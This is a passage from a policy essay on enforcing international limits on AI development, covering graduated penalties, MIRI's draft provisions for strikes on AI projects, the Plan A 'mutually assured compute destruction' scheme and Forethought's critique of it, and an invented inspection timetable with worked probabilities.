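A government that chooses a penalty only after finding a violation will face all the pressures that Iklé described. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. Egel and Vaynman favour penalties within an agreement, so that a state can punish a violation without destroying the agreement and lift the penalty when the violation ends.

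The penalties could depend on the strength of the evidence as well as the seriousness of the breach. An unexplained change in chip use might justify extra interviews. A government that reported late might lose three months' supply of licensed chips, and one proven to have filed a false report might also lose the use of some of its data centres. If the accusation turned out to be wrong, the other side could restore the chips and pay for the delay, whereas it could not undo an airstrike.

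Economic penalties may still work too slowly. A government that expects to dictate terms in six months won't worry much about sanctions that would hurt it over several years. Cutting off its chip supply or shutting its data centres would have a more immediate effect, but a government that relies on its own chip factories and data centres can ignore the cutoff and refuse the shutdown. If it won't cooperate, the strongest penalties require some way of acting without its consent.

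Someone also has to decide whether a violation happened. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would regard as authoritative and impartial. Roberts writes that by 2001 many American allies considered Washington unreliable at finding and sharing such evidence, partly because of its yellow rain accusations. He adds that disputing the evidence can be more convenient than acting on it. A standing panel of experts would have more credibility than either government, but both governments would have to trust its members before the first dispute arose.

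### Force in the MIRI draft

If other measures fail, MIRI's draft authorises "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks on an AI project to military strikes on its hardware. Before acting, a state needs credible evidence of forbidden work aimed at superintelligence. The draft presumes this aim whenever someone exceeds its limits without permission. The state should try sanctions first unless time is short, and must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

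The attacking state judges the evidence itself, so it can attack as fast as its armed forces can move. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards, but it works by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers, because a government that knew the accusation was false would find it hard to keep its promise not to retaliate.

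MIRI argues that leaders who saw superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival would accept such risks, and calls the result "verification at gunpoint". A government that could not convince the others that it had stopped would face the destruction of its AI infrastructure. This threat might deter an obvious violation. But one MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and strikes could not target those chips unless someone found them.

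### Plan A's mutual destruction of compute

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on rivals finding ways to sabotage each other's projects. Plan A would build the means of sabotage into the agreement and call this "mutually assured compute destruction". *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, describes the arrangement. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other side. If either government caught the other cheating, it would withhold the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

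Switching off the chips could take minutes, but Forethought doubts that detection would be fast enough. Plan A slows research on algorithms while letting the world's stock of chips grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The forecasters estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise take a year might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also send out its models and methods before the attack, or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism.

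Forethought worries most that the victim of a violation would decide not to act. If China caught the United States cheating, carrying out the threat would destroy both countries' data centres, along with chip factories and much of the industry that robots had built. It might also leave China further behind, because each country would keep its older chips in storage, where they would survive, and the United States would have far more of them. China's compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth.

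A nuclear power that holds back does not provoke retaliation, which helps to keep the peace, but under a transparency regime the same restraint would let a cheater win. The threat of retaliation is credible only if both governments still believe that a fast intelligence explosion would endanger them too, and a new president might not believe it.

The plan also has no agreed way to judge ambiguous evidence. A reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario pointed to an episode in which American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban. The reader contrasted this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show whether missiles are coming, and said the signal with AI might be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree.

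One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and that they would welcome a better one. The reply is fair, but a mistake could still destroy most of both economies. Forethought raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but also make a false alarm more dangerous. If such a system had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 31 per cent.

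### One suspected breakthrough, day by day

The following invented timetable combines MIRI's deadlines with an automatic right of inspection, an automatic pause and a panel of three experts, one from each state and a chair whom both accepted in advance. The laboratory has been hiding its fourfold speed-up for six months. On day 0, logs show that its internal research now uses a large share of the computing power that used to serve customers. The rival puts the chance of a hidden breakthrough at 30 per cent, as in the earlier false-alarm example. Each day at the new speed gives the laboratory three extra days' work.

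| Day | What happens | Extra work since day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rival asks for an explanation | None |
| 1 | The government acknowledges the request | 3 days |
| 5 | It says the laboratory lost a large customer, but provides no records | 15 days |
| 6 | The rival makes a formal challenge, and the laboratory must stop using the new system for research | 18 days |
| 7 | Inspectors arrive, copy the project records and begin interviews | 18 days |
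| 14 | The panel gives its first opinion | 18 days |
| 28 | The panel gives its ruling | 18 days |

Without the pause, the laboratory would have gained 84 extra days of work by day 28. Like a standstill, the pause works only if inspectors can check that the research has stopped.

By day 14 the inspectors have found that several projects finished early. Suppose they would find this in 80 per cent of cases with a hidden speed-up and 20 per cent of cases without one. The probability of a hidden speed-up then rises from 30 to 63 per cent. That is too low to justify a heavy penalty, so the panel extends the pause and orders a supervised test, in which researchers attempt similar projects with the new system and with last year's.

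Suppose the test would show a large gain in 90 per cent of cases with a speed-up and 5 per cent of cases without one. If it shows a large gain, the probability of a speed-up rises to 97 per cent, and the panel rules that the government broke its duty to report. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 15 per cent and the pause ends. An innocent laboratory would have lost 22 days' use of its best research system and shown its records to a rival. It should receive compensation, although payment would not undo the disclosure.

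If the government is guilty, the panel still has to deal with the 18 months' worth of extra work the laboratory gained in the six months before day 0. The panel could order the government to give the rival the method and keep its own laboratory at the old speed. The rival would then catch up in about six months. But this would only restore the balance, so by Iklé's reasoning it would do little to deter the next government. Extending the order for another six months would put the cheater about 18 months' worth of work behind the rival.

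The government could reject such a ruling or turn the inspectors away on day 7. As in Iraq, turning them away would not prove guilt. The panel could still treat the refusal itself as a violation and apply the agreed penalty without deciding what was inside the laboratory, but it could not stop the laboratory from going back to work.
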